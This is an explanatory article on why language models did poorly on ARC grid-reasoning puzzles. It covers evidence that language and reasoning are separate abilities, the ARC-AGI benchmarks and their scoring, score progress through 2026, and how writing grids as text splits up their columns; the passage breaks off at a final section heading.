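# Language Ability and Abstract Reasoning in AI: Why Language Models Struggled with Grid Puzzles, and Whether Reasoning Needs Pattern Recognition

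## Language skill, abstract reasoning and the grid puzzles that compare them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which by the early 2020s wrote grammatical, coherent prose on almost any subject. But they did badly on the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People can solve most of these puzzles without practice. Each puzzle, or grid task, is made of coloured squares and contains no words. The solver has to work out a rule from a few solved examples and apply it to a new grid.

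The weakness lasted about five years and has largely gone from the best systems. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how robust their answers are, describes the original ARC as close to saturation, meaning that leading models have little room left to improve their scores. Why did systems so good with language find such simple puzzles hard, and what changed? These questions raise the older ones of whether language skill and reasoning ability are one capacity or two, and whether reasoning by rules depends on recognising patterns.

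### One task, solved by hand

In the grid task below, 0 stands for an empty black cell, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. The two solved pairs are the demonstrations. The solver has to fill in the question marks.

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
2 0 0     0 0 2       3 0 0     0 0 3       1 0 0     ? ? ?
2 2 0  →  0 2 2       3 0 0  →  0 0 3       0 4 0  →  ? ? ?
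2 0 0     0 0 2       3 3 0     0 3 3       0 4 4     ? ? ?
```

The rule is to flip the grid from left to right, as a mirror would. The answer, row by row, is 0 0 1, then 0 4 0, then 4 4 0. In the programming language Python the rule takes two lines, which reverse the order of the cells in every row:

```
def solve(grid):
    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

The red shape looks the same upside down, so a half turn explains the first demonstration as well as a mirror does. The green shape rules out the half turn, which would put the row with two green cells at the top. Swapping the first and third columns also fits both demonstrations and gives the right test answer. That rule would differ from the mirror rule only on a wider grid, so a correct answer here does not show which of the two the solver used.

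Pattern recognition is the fast detection of familiar structure, learned or built in, without step-by-step derivation. It lets a solver see the red cells as a single shape and the output as its reflection. Higher-order reasoning is working out and applying rules about relations, rather than recognising items one by one. A solver uses it to rule out a half turn from the evidence of the green shape, and to apply the flip to blue and yellow, which appear in neither demonstration. The line between the two is blurred in a puzzle this easy, since an adult familiar with mirror images may see the answer without working it out.

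A solver can find the output grid by induction or transduction. In induction, it states the rule explicitly, for instance as the program above, and applies it to the test input. In transduction, it produces the output grid directly, without stating a rule. Induction has the practical advantage that the solver can first run the program on the demonstrations and discard it if it gets them wrong. Chollet was referring to induction when he suggested that researchers treat ARC as a problem of program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples of what they should do.

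### What predicting text teaches

A language model works on tokens, which may be words, word fragments or single digits. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which each position in the text receives information from other positions through a mechanism called attention.

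A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The network predicts tokens in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further for narrower purposes. The pretraining objective has nothing to do with grids or mirrors, so a freshly pretrained model can apply to the task above only what it learned from predicting text.

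A language model picks up some abilities better than others, and *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) provides useful terms for describing this unevenness. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including which strings could be words (*blick* could be English, *bnick* could not), what words mean and how they combine. A speaker with formal competence says that the keys to the old kitchen cabinet *are* on the table, although the nearest noun is singular, and accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" but rejects "a days". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to get things done in the world. It draws on abilities that are not specific to language, of which the paper singles out formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and social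 reasoning.

The models' formal skills were better than many linguists had thought possible for a system that learns from word statistics. One small model, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, scored 86% on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, compared with 89% for people. The models' functional skills were less consistent. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could reliably add two-digit numbers but not three-digit numbers. Models also handled the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, so are the semantics.

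Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to argue against two common mistakes: concluding that a system must think well because it writes fluently, and concluding that it is a poor model of language because it fails at reasoning. Grid tasks suit this argument because they require reasoning but almost no grammar. The paper's latest revision is from April 2024, and its verdicts on what models could not do are out of date, but the distinction does not depend on them. Mahowald and colleagues also argue that a model could in principle acquire a good deal of functional competence from text alone, because so much human knowledge is written down.

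### Language and reasoning in the brain

The main evidence for treating language skill and abstract reasoning as separate abilities comes from studies of the human brain. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review about two decades of this evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Brain scans show that a set of connected areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when a person reads, hears, speaks or signs sentences. This language network barely responds when the same person does arithmetic, judges a logical argument or reads computer code. Many of those tasks activate a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, which also responds to unfamiliar problems and heavy loads on working memory.

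Brain scans alone can show which areas are active during a task but not which ones a person needs for it, so researchers also study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their words and grammar but can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about cause and effect. Conversely, people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have close to typical language despite an intellectual disability. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought tested so far.

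The experiment closest to a grid task comes from Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026). Participants saw a short list of numbers and the list it turned into, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7. They had to infer the rule, try it on a new list, and repeat this until they found it. The rules included adding two to every number, deleting repeats and rotating the list, and each could be written as a short program. This is the same kind of task as the mirror puzzle, but with one-dimensional lists instead of two-dimensional grids.

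Two people with profound aphasia took part. Both had trouble telling who did what in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". One solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from participants without brain damage. On a standard test of finding the missing picture in a visual pattern matrix, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

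When healthy volunteers did the number task in a scanner, their multiple demand network responded more strongly while they were inferring a rule than while they were applying one they already knew. The language network also responded slightly more during inference, but this effect, though statistically reliable, was less than a quarter the size of its response to sentences. In deduction, harder syllogisms activated neither network more than easier ones did and drew on other areas instead, which suggests that "reasoning" may be several abilities.

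Some researchers dispute that language and reasoning are separate. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia or language delay* reports that people with impaired language also had impaired reasoning. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a scanning study of native signers of Japanese Sign Language, found activity in left-hemisphere language areas while the signers solved picture puzzles, and argues that reasoning is tightly coupled to basic linguistic operations. Kean and colleagues have a fair answer to the first kind of finding. A stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas together, so one injury can easily impair two separate abilities, and a single clear case of one ability surviving without the other is stronger evidence than many cases in which both decline. The scanning result is harder to dismiss, though activity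 in a brain area during a task does not show that the area is necessary for the task.

On balance, the strong claim that adults need words and grammar to infer a rule looks untenable. Language could still help with reasoning, though. Kean and colleagues accept that it helps people learn abstract concepts, and that words or other symbols can hold the intermediate results of a calculation. Their study tested only adults, and just two of them had aphasia.

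How much of this applies to machines is uncertain. The human evidence shows that fluent language does not guarantee reasoning, but a network that starts from language might still learn to reason, because it need not divide its work as a brain does. Mahowald and colleagues guessed that models would benefit from separate mechanisms for the two competences, whether engineers build them in or training produces them. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates whether current models contain such separate mechanisms.

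### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet designed the grid puzzles because he was dissatisfied with how AI researchers measured progress. They usually picked a task that seems to demand intelligence of people, such as chess, and measured how well a machine performed it. Chollet objected that a developer can get a high score on any fixed task by building knowledge of the task into the system or supplying unlimited practice, and the result may be a superb chess player that can do nothing else. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because that person had to learn the game from scratch with an ordinary human mind, but we can't make the same inference about a machine that reached that level in a different way.

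His alternative defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure is relative to four things:

- the *scope*, or range of tasks under consideration;
- the *priors*, meaning what the system knows before it starts;
- its *experience*, the practice or data it gets on each task;
- the *generalisation difficulty*, or how far the situations in the final test depart from those in the practice.

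The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs. Its core is a ratio, here much simplified:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

If two systems reach the same skill after the same practice, the one that started with less built-in knowledge counts as more intelligent. The formalism also distinguishes between the system that learns and the "skill program" it produces. In the mirror puzzle, the solver is the intelligent system, and the two lines of Python are the skill program. The program flips grids perfectly but has no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

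*PotARCin* interprets Chollet's definition to mean that, for a single grid task, the demonstrations are the experience and the rule is the skill. The experience is therefore tiny and easy to control. A language model's priors are harder to control, because it is hard to determine what a network has absorbed from a large share of the web. Accuracy on the puzzles is thus a rather indirect measure of what Chollet defined. It also leaves out cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

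### Core knowledge, and why the puzzles have no words

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted tasks that assume only what people know from birth or soon after. He took the list from core knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, which proposes four systems:

- *Objects.* The world divides into things that hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact. In a grid, a patch of touching cells of one colour is an object, and it may slide until it hits another.
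- *Goals.* Some things act with a purpose. A grid has no time in it, but people often read an input and output as the start and end of a purposeful movement, such as a line that finds its way around an obstacle.
- *Number.* People can count, compare, add and subtract small quantities. ARC keeps them below about ten.
- *Geometry and topology.* This covers lines, symmetry, rotation, distance, and being inside or outside something. The mirror puzzle relies mostly on this system.

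The tasks exclude anything a person has to learn from a culture, including language, arrows and pictures of cats. If solving a puzzle required knowing a word, the result might show only whether the solver had seen that word before. This exclusion makes the puzzles awkward for a language model, whose great advantage is the amount of text it was trained on.

Chollet acknowledged that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it well. He also wrote that a system with fewer priors than a person is at a disadvantage on the test. A language model that reads a grid as a string of digits may lack the sense of an object that a person gets from looking. It could then fail because it lacks core knowledge, rather than because it cannot infer rules, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

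### The tests and their scoring

Chollet's original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each task has about three demonstrations and usually a single test input. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with a median of about nine rows and ten columns, and use up to ten colours. The solver must work out the output grid's size as well as its contents.

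Scoring is by exact match, so a grid with one wrong cell earns zero. Random guessing is almost certain to fail, since even a 3×3 output has a billion possible colourings. Even a solver that has the right idea and fills in each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole 9×10 grid right only about 40% of the time, and a 30×30 grid about once in 8,500 tries. A low score can therefore reflect mistakes in applying a puzzle's rule as well as a failure to find it.

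The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. Chollet gave solvers three per test input, to allow for ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the grid, and after each attempt they learned only whether it was right. A second attempt lets a solver hedge instead of committing to one answer. For example, someone who had seen only the red shape above could submit both the mirror image and the half turn. A second attempt helps even without hedging. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the other, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)², so a 60% chance of success rises to 84%. One solver's attempts tend to share errors, so the real gain is usually smaller, but a score from two attempts is still not comparable with a score from one.

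ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but makes the rules more complex. Its tasks involve several steps, rules that apply in sequence, and symbols whose meaning the solver must infer from the task. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that more than 400 untrained people helped calibrate ARC-AGI-2. They took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the series.

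Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, instead made the tasks easier. They were concerned with the difference between performance, the score a system gets, and competence, the ability that the score is meant to measure. A system that solves one counting puzzle may have found a trick that works only for that puzzle. ConceptARC therefore has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480, and solvers get three guesses per input. The tasks for a given concept look quite different from one another. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape in one task, and only the lines that share an orientation in another. Success across all the tasks for a concept is much better evidence that a solver has the concept than success on any single task.

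ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, drops the demonstrations. It has 135 small turn-based games, or environments, each with several levels, played on a 64×64 grid with 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo and the option of clicking on a cell, and isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who could play each game only once. At least two people completed each game, and on that basis the foundation calls the benchmark fully solvable by humans. That standard doesn't require most players to succeed. All ten people who tried one of the public games finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another.

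Its scores reflect how few actions a system takes as well as whether it completes each level. For each completed level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI system needed, and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. A system that beats the baseline can score at most 115% for a level. Later levels count for more than early ones. In a game of five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A system can therefore score 20% on such a game by finishing only the first two levels with the human number of actions, or by finishing all five with a little over twice that number.

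## How wide the gap was and how far it has closed

In 2023 several research groups gave language models ARC tasks as text, and the best results were around 10–12%. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) compares those results with the scores of people and of a program that used no language model. In one limited study, people solved 84% of the tasks they tried. The program, which won a public contest in 2020 by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, solved 21% of a hidden set of 100 tasks. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the groups drew on different parts of the corpus, but people scored far higher than the language models, and the program scored somewhat higher.

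### GPT-4 on exams and on grids

The same generation of models did very well on written exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, a comfortable pass. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86% of the questions right.

Moskvichev and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easy grid tasks, and it scored 25%. Their prompt was very bare, so the low score might have reflected a misunderstanding of the instructions. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave a later version of GPT-4 detailed instructions and a solved example. They also tested GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, on 48 "minimal" tasks, which were so simple that the human study had used them to check that participants were paying attention.

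| | People | 2020 contest winner | GPT-4, grids as text | GPT-4V, grids as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 480 ConceptARC test inputs | 91% | 52% | 33% | not tested |
| 48 minimal tasks | 95% | 81% | 65–69% | 23–25% |

Better instructions helped but closed only a small part of the gap. By concept, GPT-4 did best on puzzles about the top and bottom of a flat picture, at 60–63%, and worst on extracting objects from a grid, at 13%. People did worst on ordering, at 83%, still well above GPT-4's best.

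The score fell by more than half when GPT-4V was given the grids as images, although seeing them as people do might have been expected to help. GPT-4V could not reliably copy a grid from an image into text, so the researchers asked it to describe the output grid in words. They marked an answer wrong if the model found the rule but misdescribed the grid, and right if it stated a wrong rule but described the correct grid. The 23–25% score therefore reflects errors in seeing the grids as well as errors in reasoning.

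### The case that language models were weak abstract reasoners

A single family of puzzles might be unrepresentative. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, a paper for the AI conference IJCAI 2024, Gendron, Bao and colleagues tested models on seven sets of problems, including ARC. In others, the model had to work out what had been done to a list of numbers, which objects made a light switch on, or which item completed a Raven matrix (the grid of shapes familiar from IQ tests). The researchers turned the visual puzzles into text, either as English descriptions or as symbols.

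GPT-4 was the best model overall, and on the multiple-choice sets its accuracy can be compared with guessing:

| Puzzle | Guessing | GPT-4, English descriptions | GPT-4, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects switch on the light | 33% | 27% | 51% |
| Raven matrices | 12.5% | 70% | 54% |

A model can score below chance here because it has to write out its choice, and it sometimes writes something that is not on the list. GPT-4's score on Raven matrices looks respectable, but Gendron and colleagues suspect it overstates the model's ability, because the test is old and standard and some version of it may have been in the training data. On ARC itself, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model would have placed 11th and 14th in the 2020 contest, but they still failed the vast majority of the tasks.

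The researchers also tried several remedies that did not work. Prompting the models to write out their reasoning brought no overall gain. A newer GPT-4, asked for a program instead of an answer, scored 28% on the number lists, and 40% when the researchers discarded programs that failed on the solved examples. On a harder set, in which one number points to the others that matter, accuracy was 15% with or without this filter. Nearly all the programs ran, so invalid code does not explain the low scores.

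Extra training was a partial exception. A small open model, LLaMA2, went from 14% to 98% on Raven matrices described in English after practice on matrices of the same kind. On matrices with four shapes in each picture instead of one, it got 56%. The researchers read the drop as a failure to generalise, which seems a little harsh because 56% is far above both chance and the 7% the model scored without the extra training. But the same model scored only 9% when the puzzles were written as symbols instead of English.

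Gendron and colleagues concluded that the models understood the instructions but struggled to recognise unfamiliar abstract patterns. The models' scores are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it, because failing to recognise a rule and failing to work it out by reasoning produce the same wrong answer.

### Reasoning models and the first two tests

The title of that paper was out of date by the end of 2024, at least for the best system. According to dated entries on ARC Prize's *Blog*, the record in the foundation's contest passed 40% on ARC-AGI-1 in July of that year, and a preview of OpenAI's o3 achieved a "breakthrough high score" on 20 December. o3 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The preview scored 76%, and 88% with much more computation. OpenAI reported the same 88% for o3 on GPQA Diamond,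 a set of graduate-level science questions, so for this one model and this one test, the gap between written exams and grid puzzles had almost closed.

It matters which puzzles a system faced, because anyone can download the public sets and a model may have seen them in training. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers. It keeps a private set on offline machines and uses it only to rank contest entries. In 2024 the organisers split ARC-AGI-1's 200 hidden tasks into 100 semi-private and 100 private ones, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on evolving programs to solve ARC. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 of each. The o3 scores are for the semi-private set.

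ARC-AGI-2 reopened the gap when it came out in March 2025. The most capable AI systems at first scored only a few per cent, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, on tasks that at least two people had each solved within two attempts. That standard is lenient for people, but the AI scores were so low that people were still clearly ahead.

That lead lasted little more than a year. ARC Prize's table of scores, *Results*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and its GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, also from November, still describes people as far ahead of AI on these benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

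ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the leading models. Ten entries in the table, from three companies, have the same score of 98.5%. That means each missed one and a half of the 100 tasks, presumably because a task with two test inputs can be half right. The models may all be failing the same one or two puzzles.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to full marks in eight months

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, on 25 March 2026. The best verified score at launch was 0.51% on the semi-private games, which *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives as its starting point. *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (The Decoder) reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still scored below 1% that spring. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached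 30.16% two weeks later. GPT-6 scored 99.95% at the start of September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

The sharpest contrast between the two kinds of ability came in July 2026, and it puzzled OpenAI's own researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that members of the public can finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

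Part of the gap comes from the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives, what it keeps between steps and which tools it can use. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's own set-up kept that reasoning and roughly tripled the score.

The September and November figures come from a different harness than the July ones, which complicates the timeline. ARC Prize now runs models in both harnesses. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the provider adapter, it can also use its developer's own features for preserving earlier reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the strongest version of GPT-6 scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% in the standard harness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%,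 while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The fairest like-for-like scores are therefore 0.51% in March, 7.78% and then 30.16% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November. That is a very large rise for eight months, though still short of 100%. Someone who sees only "7.78% to 99.95%" would credit the model with some of the improvement that came from the harness.

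With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing humans from machines, because an AI system might need far more trial and error than a person even when it won.

### The offline competition

Commercial models run on their owners' servers, with as much hardware as the owners will pay for. The annual ARC Prize competition sets much tighter limits. Entries have no internet access during evaluation, so they can't call GPT or Claude, and winners must publish their code. For ARC-AGI-2, an entry gets twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 120 hidden tasks, an average of six minutes per task.

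According to ARC Prize, the winning team in 2025, NVARC, scored 24.0% on the private set, and the next two teams scored 16.5% and 12.6%. The grand prize target was 85%. In the results released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed it. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs had the best score, 72.56%, and that contest's grand prize remains unclaimed.

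These scores may be the most persuasive in the record, although they are not the highest. The private puzzles never reach a company's servers, so leaked answers in the training data are a very unlikely explanation for 91.25%. A bigger budget for each puzzle also can't explain the winner's lead over the 2025 score, at least not a budget on the scale that commercial developers can afford. The entries differed mostly in their training on the puzzles and in the software around the model.

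One highly ranked entry gives an idea of how much that software can add. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle. On the public leaderboard, which contestants can see while the contest runs, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2, and a version for the games scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same family, scores 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's table, but it is a smaller model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

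At the other extreme, Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion), trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is well above the winning score in the 2025 competition, though on a different hidden set, and it suggests that a system can solve some of these puzzles without first learning to write like GPT-4.

### Which models still fall short

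Among smaller and cheaper models the old gap is easy to find. These are some of the entries in ARC Prize's table from the autumn of 2026, with three leading models at the top:

| Model (developer) | Listed | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 Nov | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 Nov | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 Nov | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
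| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 28 Sep | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 Nov | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 7 Oct | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 15 Oct | 22.7% | 1.9% | no score |

Smaller models are behind on ARC-AGI-2, but they are catching up fast. Inkling Small scored 40.1% at the end of July, and its successor doubled that score in a little over three months.

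Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but on the ARC-AGI-3 games Sonnet gets 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Models that are nearly equal on the static puzzles can therefore differ greatly in whatever else the games require. The squared scoring formula exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a system that finished every level with six times the human number of actions would get less than 3%. A more favorable harness might also raise the low scores, but a threefold gain like GPT-5.6's would still leave both Inkling 2 Small and Claude Haiku 5.5 under 10%.

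Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did not reach the games. It scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 21% scored by the program that won the 2020 contest, and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which is in the range of the best systems when that test was new.

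## What happens to a grid when it is written as text

Language models have mostly received ARC puzzles as text. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) explains that text gives the exact value of every cell, and reports that simply replacing it with images lowers scores. The usual conversion replaces each colour with a digit and writes out the rows from top to bottom, ending each with a line break. The red shape in the mirror puzzle, for example, becomes 200, 220 and 200 on three lines. A program called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens. The conversion loses no information, because anyone could redraw the grid from the digits, but cells that touch in the grid can end up far apart in the text.

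### Neighbours 21 tokens apart

Suppose that each cell is one token and each row ends with one separator. A row of a 20-column grid then takes 21 tokens. A cell's right-hand neighbour is 1 token away, and the cell directly below it is 21 away. In a grid *W* columns wide, counting rows, columns and tokens from zero, the cell in row *r* and column *c* has the position

position = *r* × (*W* + 1) + *c*

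The cell directly below another is therefore *W* + 1 tokens later, so the distance depends on the grid's width. It is 4 tokens in the mirror puzzle and 31 in the widest ARC grids. If a puzzle's input is 20 columns wide and its output 10, the distance is 21 tokens in the input and 11 in the output.

Attention can link tokens at any distance, so the model can connect a cell to the one below it. But it has to identify which of several hundred tokens represents that lower cell, and many of the others are the same digit.

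Writing a grid as text breaks up columns the most. A horizontal line of five cells is five tokens in a row, while a vertical line of five stretches over 85 tokens, 80 of which are not part of the line. A solid 3×3 square becomes three short runs with 18 other tokens between each run and the next. Flipping a grid from top to bottom or from left to right is the same operation on paper, but the two flips differ in text. A model can flip a grid from top to bottom by copying whole rows in reverse order, but to flip it from left to right it has to reverse the digits inside every row.

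The tokeniser can also merge neighbouring digits, so that 000 becomes one token instead of three. A separator between cells prevents this but nearly doubles the length of the text, and the cell below is then 40 tokens away. No layout is best for every task. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), a study of spatial tasks on text grids, found that removing the spaces between letters helped models with one task, but in a word search it made accuracy drop faster as the grids grew.

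Digits also introduce an order that the colours do not have. Green is written as 3 and red as 2, and models have mostly been trained on text that uses digits as numbers. If a demonstration turns blue into red and green into yellow, the digits go from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. The rule "add one" fits both changes and predicts that yellow will turn grey, but someone looking at colours would be unlikely to think of it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) bears on such number-based rules, and it also tested whether strict marking of the answer's layout was lowering scores. Accepting answers with stray brackets or commas made little difference.

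### GPT-4 and vertical objects

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested how much the text layout affected GPT-4's performance. They chose 50 easy ARC tasks that a search program with only 15 grid functions had already solved. GPT-4 solved 13 when the grids were written with colour names and 12 when they were written with digits, so the numerical order of the digits was probably not the main obstacle. When the digits had no separators, it solved 9.

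The researchers then took tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and rotated them 90 degrees. The rule stayed the same apart from its direction, but objects that had been unbroken runs of text were now scattered through it, and scattered objects became unbroken runs. They also wrote new puzzles with single-row grids, called 1D-ARC. Finally, they used the search program's object finder to replace the raw cells with a list of objects and their properties.

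| GPT-4, tasks solved out of 50 | Raw cells | List of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ARC tasks | 13 | 23 |
| Fill, horizontal / vertical | 46 / 1 | 48 / 49 |
| Move, horizontal / vertical | 12 / 0 | 21 / 20 |
| Pile, horizontal / vertical | 32 / 0 | 42 / 37 |
| One row: move by 1 cell | 33 | 50 |
| One row: move by 3 cells | 12 | 49 |
| One row: recolour by size | 14 | 40 |

The drop from 46 to 1 is hard to explain except by the layout. Turning the puzzles on their side did not change the filling rule, and the model could apply that rule well enough to solve 46 of the horizontal puzzles.

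GPT-4 solved only 12 of 50 one-row puzzles in which a block had to move three cells. A block's cells stay together in the text of these puzzles, so layout was not the whole problem. GPT-4's success with lists of objects suggests that it had trouble counting cells in a run of the same colour.

The gain from lists should be discounted somewhat, because part of each puzzle was done before GPT-4 began. The object finder can divide a grid in several ways, and for each task the researchers used the division that the search program selected as best for solving it. The tasks were also ones the program was known to handle. Across all 400 ARC training tasks, lists raised the number GPT-4 solved only from 81 to 97. They did improve its explanations, with correct reasoning for 20 of the 23 easy tasks it solved using lists, compared with 3 of the 13 it solved using raw cells.

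### Larger grids, same rules

If layout is a serious obstacle, larger grids should be harder for models even when the rule is no harder. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024), Mikel Bober-Irizar sorted the public ARC tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstrations. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks and badly above about 512 cells. o3's performance held up until about 4,096 cells. People's solve rates, taken from a study that gave each task to about ten online workers, did not depend on size. o3 did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest ones.

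Large tasks might still differ from small ones in some way that affects only machines, so Bober-Irizar also enlarged individual tasks by duplicating every row and column. This quadruples the number of cells but leaves the idea of the puzzle much the same. The reasoning model o1-mini had solved 39 of these tasks on its first try at normal size, but it solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

Chance accounts for little of that drop. o1-mini had solved 57 puzzles in an earlier test and solved 39 of them again, or 68%. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on another try at the original size. Copying errors could explain more of the drop, since one wrong cell makes an answer wrong and the enlarged answers have four times as many cells. The experiment can't distinguish failing to find the rule from failing to write out the answer, and o3 sometimes had the right idea but skipped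 a row.

If the order of the text is at fault, models should do better when they read a grid by columns as well as by rows. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), Bober-Irizar and Soumya Banerjee gave models three versions of each puzzle: the original, one with rows and columns swapped, and one turned by 90 degrees. The number of tasks solved, out of 400 easier ones, rose from 59 to 85 for GPT-4 and from 18 to 37 for LLaMA-65B, an open model. However, the models also got three guesses instead of one, which would have raised the totals anyway, so the rotated puzzles of Xu and colleagues are clearer evidence.

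Bober-Irizar drew two conclusions about o3's sudden jump in score. Earlier models may have reasoned better than their ARC scores suggested, because they failed on large grids before they could apply their reasoning. And o3's gain in reasoning may have been smaller than its gain in score. Most ARC tasks have roughly 1,000 cells in their demonstrations, so a model whose limit rises from 512 to 4,096 cells can suddenly attempt most of the test. These conclusions don't rule out that o3 reasoned better than its predecessors, since stronger reasoning may help a model keep track of a large grid.

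### Composition, format and writing order

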